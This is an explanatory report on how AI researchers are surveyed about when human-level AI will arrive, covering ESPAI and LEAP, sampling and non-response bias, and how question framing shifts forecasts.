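# How experts are asked to forecast AI research, and what biases their answers

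## What expert elicitation is and why AI research relies on it

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting judgements, usually probabilities, from people who know a subject. Researchers use it when a decision depends on something that nobody can yet measure or calculate. In artificial intelligence (AI), this is most often the year in which machines will be able to do a particular task, or all work, as well as people can. The computer scientist Donald Michie reported a 1972 poll in which sixty-seven British and American colleagues estimated how far off adult human-level machine intelligence was. Half a century later, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted nineteen surveys of this general kind.

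Much of the recent evidence comes from two projects. The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting people who had published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. LEAP surveys the same panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists in repeated rounds, or "waves", with new questions each time. It also puts these questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, whatever their field.

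### What an elicitation collects

The simplest answer an expert can give is a single probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters judged how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. An organiser can also fix the probability and ask for a date, such as the year by which the expert thinks an event has an even chance of happening. Dates for two different probabilities give a range. If the expert supplies enough dates and probabilities, the organiser can draw a full distribution, which assigns a probability to every year.

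Experts disagree, so organisers usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five researchers answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2300, the median is 2040, but the mean is 2093 because one answer is so late. Müller and Bostrom (2016) found a similar gap in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, for which they surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013. The median year for an even chance of their milestone was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so all the outliers were late. They could also answer "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. About one person in six answered "never" when asked for the year by which they saw a 90% chance. If those answers were counted as the latest, as they presumably should be, the median for that question would probably be later than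 the published 2075.

A cumulative distribution is a curve showing, for each year, the probability that an event will have happened by then. Someone who gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090 has fixed three points on the curve, which implies a 40% probability that the event happens between 2030 and 2045. The curve can never fall, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2045. Zhang and colleagues discarded twelve answers from published AI researchers that broke this rule. Forecasters use "median" both for the year when one person's curve crosses 50% and for the middle answer among everyone surveyed.

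In practice, few people would draw a curve themselves. For the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a gamma distribution (a smooth two-parameter curve) to them, and averaged the curves. Their headline dates are the years at which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Zhang and colleagues point out that one advantage of curves is that they treat near misses fairly. A forecaster who says only that an event is likely by 7 July looks foolish if it happens on 14 July, while one who gives a curve also gets credit for the probability placed on the later date. However, fitting a gamma curve assumes that the event will eventually happen, because the curve always climbs to 100%. A respondent who suspects that the event may never happen is therefore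 treated as sure that it will.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, good calibration means that about seven of them happen; if only four happen, the forecaster was overconfident. Judging calibration takes many questions with known outcomes, so an observer can learn almost nothing about it from a single forecast, such as a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2047.

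### Polls, markets and trend lines

Expert elicitation uses people's opinions as evidence about a future event, so their accuracy matters, whereas an opinion poll only measures what a population thinks. In 2006, the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 50 of the 123 votes went to "more than 50 years" and another 50 to "never". The votes recorded attitudes, but not how sure each voter was. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, also ran a survey for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. The 475 respondents used a verbal scale to rate how likely it was that scaling up current methods alone would lead to general intelligence, and gave no dates.

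Opinion polling and forecasting can overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts in the eighth wave of LEAP expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be somewhat or very positive. That is closer to an opinion, since people could still dispute it after the twenty years were up, but the same questionnaire also asks for forecasts with precise terms. ESPAI combines the two in a different way. AI Impacts recruits as a pollster would, writing to every author it can reach to get a fair picture of the field, and readers then use the resulting date as a forecast.

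In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 30 cents, observers read the price as a probability of roughly 30%. Traders decide for themselves whether to take part, risk their own money, and can change their position at any time. However, they don't have to explain their trades. Markets are also poorly suited to long-range forecasts, because a contract on an event decades away ties up money for decades.

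Trend extrapolation also requires judgement, because an analyst who extends a measured quantity, such as scores on a test, has to choose which trend to extend. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate. He often forecast something halfway between, but the faster trend held. Extrapolation can also start from judgement, as it does in one part of ESPAI. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and then projected the same pace forward. If a researcher thought the area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the projection would be twenty more. The median projection was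 19 years, not far from the 24 years that the direct question about human-level machines produced.

When a trend is measurable and somebody trusts the model, there is little reason to ask experts, as AI Impacts concedes. Its *FAQ* on survey methods makes the case for asking them when no such model exists. A government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is already relying on a guess about the future, and the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Critics may object that AI researchers have no valid technical basis for such predictions. AI Impacts largely accepts the point about reliability and advises readers to treat the results as rough estimates. That seems right, and it means an elicitation only has to improve on unexamined assumptions, which it can do without being accurate to the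 year.

### Three names for the milestone

Most of the main questions concern one of three events, whose definitions vary more than their names. ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as arriving when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, so HLMI could arrive while most people still had their jobs. Respondents place the two events decades apart, even though they look nearly identical.

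Other researchers have used the term HLMI for easier targets. Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Zhang and colleagues used the H to mean "human-level" instead of "high-level". They asked when machines would collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

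Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning, and LEAP's organisers wrote their own definition. They define it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This bar is lower than ESPAI's in two respects, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than the person. In this report, HLMI has ESPAI's meaning unless otherwise stated.

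### Why these questions are hard to answer

Weather forecasters make hundreds of similar forecasts a year and soon learn which were wrong. But human-level AI will arrive at most once, so there are no earlier cases from which to estimate how often such events happen. Müller and Bostrom knew before their survey that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people are asked. That pattern would be odd if each generation of experts were tracking real evidence about a fixed date.

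The vocabulary is a further difficulty. Müller and Bostrom feared that using "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity" in their question would lead respondents to associate the survey with a particular camp, so they coined a new term. One expert still objected that nobody could say what a "typical human" is, and the two organisers later wished they had specified what they meant by "most" professions. LEAP's organisers instead ask panelists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The question will eventually have a definite answer, but the forecast becomes one about the panel's future opinions rather than about machines.

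Feedback on AI forecasts also tends to come late, though some questions settle quickly. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the hours a human expert would need. Their median was 3.4 hours, and before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. A researcher who in 2012 gave 2040 as a forecast has had no such feedback and may well have retired by the time it comes.

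Finally, the experts surveyed specialize in AI research rather than in forecasting it. Grace and colleagues say this of their own respondents, who they note may lack general forecasting skill and know little about the non-technical forces that affect progress. Respondents seem only mildly aware of the difference. When Müller and Bostrom asked theirs to rate their expertise from 0 to 9, the averages were 6.26 for technical work in AI and 5.85 for the questions about its future.

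### The main surveys, 2009 to 2026

The table gives the year by which experts thought each event had a 50% chance of happening. The two earliest rows come from Müller and Bostrom's summary. The ESPAI 2024 figure comes from Todd, as AI Impacts did not post its report on that survey until September 2026.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Number | Event | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
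| Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel | 2009 | Attendees of a conference on AGI | 21 | Passing a third-grade school exam; passing a Turing test (conversing like a human); Nobel-level research | 2030; 2040; 2045 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | Attendees of the Winter Intelligence Conference | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Two conference audiences, a Greek AI society, highly cited AI authors | 170 | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040 |
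| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at two leading conferences | 352 | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2136 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019–20 | Authors at the same two conferences | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 2,778 | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 |
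| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at top conferences | Over 1,000 | Solving a long-open mathematics problem | About 2054 |
| AAAI panel | 2025 | AI researchers | 475 | General intelligence from scaling up current methods | No date asked |
| LEAP, wave 8 | April–May 2026 | Experts (superforecasters and the public answered separately) | At least 264, superforecasters included | AGI | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

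The entries in the last column aren't directly comparable, because they cover different events and different groups of forecasters. The LEAP figure needs particular care because its dates assume that the panel recognises AGI before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of recognition before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happened.

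The older medians record what the field believed before it had seen the systems of 2025 and 2026. The ESPAI 2024 entry, which asked about problems comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, became outdated fastest. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, about 28 years ahead of the median. Even LEAP's figures from the spring predate that result. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) was collecting revised forecasts from prominent commentators in *Quickly, There's No Time*. One of them, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, now expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. A handful of well-known individuals is not a sample of the field, but anyone who quotes 2047 or 2050 as the current expert view is quoting an old answer.

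Every figure in the table came from some or all of the same steps. Organisers write the questions and choose which experts to invite, and some of those experts reply. The experts form their judgements alone or after seeing what others think, sometimes assuming that another event has happened first. Someone then combines the answers into one number or curve and, if the question is ever resolved, scores it against what happened.

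## Who is asked and who answers

The choice of experts can shift a forecast. A poor invitation list leaves out some kinds of expert. Even a fair list can produce skewed results if people with certain opinions are more likely to answer.

### Three ways of choosing experts

AI Impacts selects its experts by a rule. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. With this rule, the organisers can't favour people they agree with, and another team could rebuild the list, though the organisers still have to choose the venues. The 2022 round had covered only two of the conferences, but adding the other four venues made little difference. Authors from the old and new venues differed by about three months in their dates for HLMI and about six years for FAOL, which the full sample put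 93 years away.

But all six venues are technical. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the list omitted the main conferences on AI ethics. The list also leaves out economists and others who study AI's effects without publishing in machine learning.

Müller and Bostrom instead pooled four groups that they could reach, whose response rates varied widely. Answers came from 72 of 111 people at a conference on AGI, 43 of 88 at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 26 of 250 members of the Greek AI society. People who attend an AGI conference presumably already consider AGI a serious prospect. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2040, while the most-cited authors gave 2050. The pooled median was also 2040, probably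 in large part because people at the AGI conference supplied 42% of the answers.

LEAP's organisers chose their panellists individually. The 339 experts comprise 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy organisations and think tanks. This breadth helps with questions about jobs or regulation, on which a machine-learning researcher may know no more than any other well-read person. But economists and policy specialists make up 55% of the panel, so LEAP's "median expert" may well not be an AI researcher. A different mix of professions could change the median even if no one changed their forecast.

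Changes in opinion are easier to detect with a standing panel than with a fresh sample. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had first put to LEAP in the summer of 2025. Since the panel was largely the same, a change in the answers mostly reflects people revising their views. ESPAI recruits again for each round, so a change between rounds can also come from a change in who replied. LEAP also includes superforecasters and members of the public as comparison groups for the experts.

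None of these methods fully captures what people inside AI companies know but haven't published. ESPAI doesn't invite researchers without a recent paper, which may exclude those whose employers keep results private. LEAP includes company staff, but they presumably can't share confidential results with the organisers, and the few who work on the most advanced systems would barely affect a median taken over 339 people.

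Insiders' expectations do seem unusual. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with American adults. 91% of staff, but only 39% of the public, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Inside knowledge is only one possible explanation, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and employees have a stake in its success. The comparison is also with the general public, so it doesn't show how far insiders differ from researchers elsewhere.

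### From 20,000 invitations to 2,778 answers

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names for ESPAI 2023 and found email addresses for 20,066. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459 people who could have replied. 3,270 people opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

The team worked hard to get even that many. In a pilot, they offered $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Respondents took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was generous. Payment should also reduce bias, because it gives people with little interest in the future of AI a reason to answer. The team also announced the survey beforehand and sent at least four reminders.

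They also kept the invitation vague. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks, so that recipients could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about danger. The concealment was imperfect because the emails linked to earlier rounds and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations.

AI Impacts argues that a 15% response rate is typical or even high for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tended to get only about 10%. It also compares ESPAI 2023 with a survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), which was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts adds that O'Donovan and colleagues excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires and appear not to have reported any effort to reduce or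 measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is judging a rival survey, but the difference in response rates is large.

A low response rate leaves more room for error, but it doesn't by itself bias the results. If the 96% who didn't reply to O'Donovan and colleagues think like the 4% who did, the results are accurate. But if 40% of respondents hold some opinion and the response rate is 15%, they make up only 6% of everyone invited, and nobody knows what the 85% who didn't reply think. The true share could be anything from 6% to 91%. With a 4% response rate, the range runs from under 2% to almost 98%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but only evidence about the people who didn't reply can narrow the range.

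### Comparing respondents with everyone else

Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to estimate each person's gender, region, seniority and type of employer. The largest gap was for people working in industry, who were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and people from Asia were 84% as likely.

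These gaps distort the results only if the groups also hold different opinions. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their absence can't have changed the totals much. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability, 5%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median probability of extremely good outcomes was slightly higher among industry researchers (12.75%) than among academics (10%). "Industry" covers any company researcher who publishes at these venues, so these results are weak evidence about the companies that publish least.

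Region of study makes more difference. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They also gave extinction or a similar catastrophe a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% among those who studied in Europe or North America. Respondents educated in Asia made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and reported where they had studied. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, as AI Impacts says, their true share is about 46%. Multiplying the missing seven percentage points by 11 years gives a rough correction that makes the survey's forecast a little under a year earlier, which is trivial next to the decades that separate individual respondents.

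Mitchell raised a different worry in Scientific American, suspecting that other busy senior people would ignore the invitation as she had. She generally ignores emails from strangers asking for more work. The citation figures support her suspicion. Yet seniority had little effect on the answers that Grace and colleagues checked. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 or more citations. The exception was people with 20 or more years in their field, of whom only 48% did so, which puts that group's median just below 5%. Neither citation counts nor years in the field made a significant difference to predicted dates for HLMI.

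### The arithmetic of non-response

Demographic checks can't show whether people's opinions about AI affect their decision to answer. In January 2024, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how large this effect might be, in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results. Roughly 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and he supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others.

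In a hypothetical AI Impacts survey, 200 of the 1,100 researchers invited are worried and 900 are not. If 33% of the worried researchers and 11% of the others reply, the survey receives 66 answers from worried researchers and 99 from the rest, for a total of 165 and a response rate of 15%. Worried researchers then give 40% of the answers, although they are only 18% of those invited.

The general formula is simplest with odds. If *s* is the share of respondents who hold an opinion, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to reply as people who don't, the true share *p* satisfies

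*p* / (1 − *p*) = (1/*k*) × *s* / (1 − *s*).

In the example, the observed odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Dividing by three gives odds of 2 to 9, or 2 out of 11, which is 18%. The table applies the formula to Christiano's 40% and to the 58% of ESPAI respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

| How likely worried researchers are to reply, compared with others | True share, if 40% of respondents give at least 10% | True share, if 58% of respondents give at least 5% |
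|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% | 73% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 58% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% | 48% |
| Twice as likely | 25% | 41% |
| Three times as likely | 18% | 31% |

Christiano thought a threefold difference implausibly large because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and it does seem unlikely that such a bland email would attract one group so much more strongly than another. Even with a threefold difference, 18% would be a lot of researchers to see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The median is more sensitive to who replies. If people who give at least 5% are about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true median falls below 5%, and a difference of that size is much easier to believe.

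A larger survey can't fix this, because extra answers reduce only random error. Another reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* proposed inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering each about $100. Even if only 600 replied, the margin of random error on a figure of 40% would be about four percentage points, much less than the 22 points that a threefold difference in response rates would produce. AI Impacts similarly suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. If reluctant researchers, once persuaded, gave the same answers as willing ones, there would be far less reason to worry about bias.

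### Do the questions put off sceptics?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was invited to take part in ESPAI 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who see AI as an existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubted that respondents were doing careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

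Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Recognising that connection could make some people more likely to answer the survey and others less likely.

AI Impacts makes two main replies. The first is that few people leave the survey once they have started. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if the people missing at both stages were the least worried, the true median for extinction or a similar catastrophe would sit at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. The second reply is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had discussed the subject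 a few times at most, so strong concern about it is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey.

These replies rule out two explanations for the 5% median. Too few sceptics quit the survey partway through to affect it, and the median is still 5% when strongly worried respondents are excluded.

But people like Dietterich are not in the data. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. That assumption is extreme, and many probably left because they were busy. AI Impacts notes that they could see no more than three pages, and that only the third mentioned extinction. Still, the 95% completion rate excludes people who declined to begin, so it can't be used to rebut an objection about them.

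The second reply has a similar gap. Respondents who had thought little about the subject still chose to take part, while colleagues who had thought just as little but found the topic silly may have deleted the email. Removing everyone who has thought hard about advanced AI also removes the informed sceptics, whose views are the subject of Dietterich's objection. Van Erven's case shows that completing the questionnaire doesn't imply approval of it. Both replies concern the risk of extinction, so they offer little reassurance about the dates for HLMI.

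There is a little direct evidence about why people decline to take part. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain their reasons. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, and argues that this would have little effect. Even if that tenth would all have answered below 5%, 53% of the whole population would still give at least 5%, assuming the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. But the 10% figure is little more than a guess.

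AI Impacts tried several combinations of logos on its 2022 invitations, including the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning about AI. Before reminders, every combination drew a response rate of 8% to 9%. AI Impacts says that this was not a careful experiment. Similar response rates also don't rule out an effect of the organisers' reputation on who replied, because a logo could attract worried researchers while repelling an equal number of sceptics.

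### Safety researchers and other specialists

AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. It estimates their maximum share of respondents from the 10.3% who said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Almost every safety researcher would choose that answer, as would some other people, so 10.3% is a rough upper limit.

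Respondents who had thought more about the subject reported more concern. Those who had given it "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. On a related question, probably 41% of the first group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the second. One table in Grace and colleagues gives 71% for the first group, but this looks like a misprint, because another table puts that group's median for the same outcome at 5%, which would be impossible if 71% had answered above 10%. The group's two percentages were probably swapped.

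Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause is unclear. Careful thought may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about the subject. Weighting the sample towards those who have thought hardest could therefore add expertise or bias, and the survey data cannot show which.

An organiser's choice of who counts as an expert can affect the result much more than any of the demographic corrections. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), several kinds of forecaster estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues list medians of 4.75% for general experts on existential risk, 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% for superforecasters. The superforecasters' median is about an eighth of the AI experts'. The figure for general experts is imprecise because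 that group had only 15 members.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reached a more reassuring conclusion with the larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, their answers did not suggest that the field is preoccupied with extinction. Differences in sampling may explain part of the contrast with ESPAI. The two results are also compatible, since someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation.

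Industry and academic researchers also differed more on policy than on ESPAI's extinction question. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of people in the AI industry would let companies train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public, and were more likely still to want companies to get explicit permission from a work's creator. A sample with too few industry researchers could therefore be misleading on some questions even if it is adequate for others.

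### A survey without a sample

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The article's summary does not name the organiser or state how many researchers responded or how they were chosen. Although the survey is described as new, the researchers may have answered it much earlier. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the report on ESPAI's 2024 round, came out some 21 months after the researchers had answered.

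In ESPAI 2023, which had a known sample, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% the current speed and 39% a faster one. The two questions differ, and opinion may well have shifted since then, given how fast AI has advanced. But selection alone could also produce a majority for slowing down. If 35% of researchers wanted slower progress and were twice as likely as their colleagues to reply, they would make up 52% of respondents. Until the sample and response rate behind the November figure are known, it is weak evidence that most AI researchers want to slow down.

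## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Wording alone can shift researchers' forecasts for human-level AI by decades. Survey organisers can measure this effect by randomly assigning respondents to one of two versions of a question. The two groups should have similar opinions, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. ESPAI has done this since 2016, and two of its 2023 comparisons found gaps of 17 and 69 years.

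### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contains two versions of the HLMI question. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities version answer "How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. Those given the fixed-years version answer "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent sees only one version, and every later question about dates uses the same framing.

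Both framings of the question ask for three points on the same cumulative probability curve. Someone who thinks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has an even chance of arriving within 20 years can write "20" beside 50% in the fixed-probabilities framing, or "50" beside 20 years in the fixed-years framing. Yet in 2023 Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point was 34 years away (about 2057) in the fixed-years framing and 17 years away (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities framing. The published date of 2047 combines answers from both.

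Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap in the raw answers from 2023, so curve-fitting did not create it. When asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving, the median respondent said in 20 years. When asked for probabilities instead, the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance only at 40 years.

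The effect was already there in the first round. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists median answers for seven milestones, and for some horizons both groups supplied a figure:

| Milestone (2016 medians) | Years ahead | Chance, when respondents named years | Chance, when respondents named probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
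| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| An occupation among the last to go | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |

In every row but the first, people asked for probabilities expected the milestone later than people asked for years. AI Impacts had seen the same pattern in pilots with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and it appeared again in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Zhang and colleagues also found it in 2019, using their own, less demanding definition of human-level machines. The fixed-probabilities framing gave timelines 57% shorter. In a statistical model that included both the framing and respondents' demographics, only the framing significantly predicted timeline length.

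AI Impacts named the effect in *Chance date bias*, a page that called the evidence modest and said the group had not seen the bias elsewhere. The later surveys make the effect hard to doubt, but they all asked similar people similar questions, so the effect could still be limited to forecasts of distant technology.

The framing matters most when comparing surveys. According to AI Impacts, earlier surveys had normally asked for years, which yields earlier dates than asking for probabilities. The 2016 ESPAI survey's pooled date for HLMI was 2061, but the figure comparable with the older surveys was 2057. Comparisons between ESPAI rounds are safer because the mix of framings stays the same. Grace and colleagues also checked the fall in HLMI dates between 2022 and 2023 among only the respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and it was still statistically significant.

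### Why the two framings might disagree

Grace and colleagues report the gap without explaining it. Anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure of a number to stay close to one they have just seen, is a possible explanation, but it does not fit the answers about FAOL. A researcher who reads "10, 20 and 50 years" may infer that the organisers consider this the plausible range, so the fixed-years framing should lead to earlier forecasts for distant milestones. Instead, researchers who saw those three horizons gave FAOL only a 3% chance within 50 years, while those who could name any year gave it 10%.

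The present fits better as an anchor. If people start from how things are today and adjust too little, those who name years will start from this year and stop too early, while those who name probabilities will start from 0%, since HLMI doesn't exist yet, and stop too low. This predicts later dates in the fixed-years framing for nearly every milestone, which is roughly what the table shows.

People may also avoid giving probabilities near 0% and 100%, which would make their answers too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. This would flatten the curve rather than shift it later. AI Impacts does describe the fixed-years curves as "a little flatter", and the upper part of the table fits this explanation, with 90% turning into 75%, 60% and 50%. But the lower part doesn't fit, because respondents gave FAOL less than 10% within 50 years when this bias would have led them to give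 it more. Respondents also gave extreme answers. In 2016 their median for FAOL within 10 years was 0%, and in 2023 Adamczewski found that over a quarter of them were 100% sure that machines could replace retail salespeople within 50 years.

The fixed-probabilities version may also suggest to respondents that HLMI will eventually become 90% likely, because it asks for the year in which that happens. Someone who doubts this can write 0% in the fixed-years version, but has to invent an enormous number in the other. Some evidently did, because in 2023 the mean answer for an even chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Others may have given a smaller number because it seemed more reasonable. If so, offering "never" as an answer, as Müller and Bostrom did, should shrink the gap between the two versions.

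An organiser could easily test these accounts against each other by showing some researchers horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years and others 20, 50 and 100. If the two groups give different chances for 20 years, the offered numbers matter; otherwise, anchoring on those numbers is not the explanation.

None of this establishes which framing gives better forecasts, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know. The closest evidence comes from questions on other subjects. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people, recruited online, to forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. In one format, participants divided 100% among fixed ranges of values. In the other, they were given fixed probabilities (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%) and named a value for each. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first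 survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges.

Fixed probabilities therefore seem better at revealing who forecasts well. That doesn't mean they produce more accurate answers on average, or that 2040 is a better date than 2057. Part of the difference may also come from the scoring. Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggested that the score for the other format gives people similar results when outcomes are unsurprising. Fixed probabilities also confused some participants, whose five values did not rise in order.

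### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, and Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in each of the three rounds they compared. The organisers assigned these questions at random too, and 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

The HLMI definition requires that machines "can accomplish every task", while the FAOL definition requires that they "could be built" for "any occupation". Both questions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

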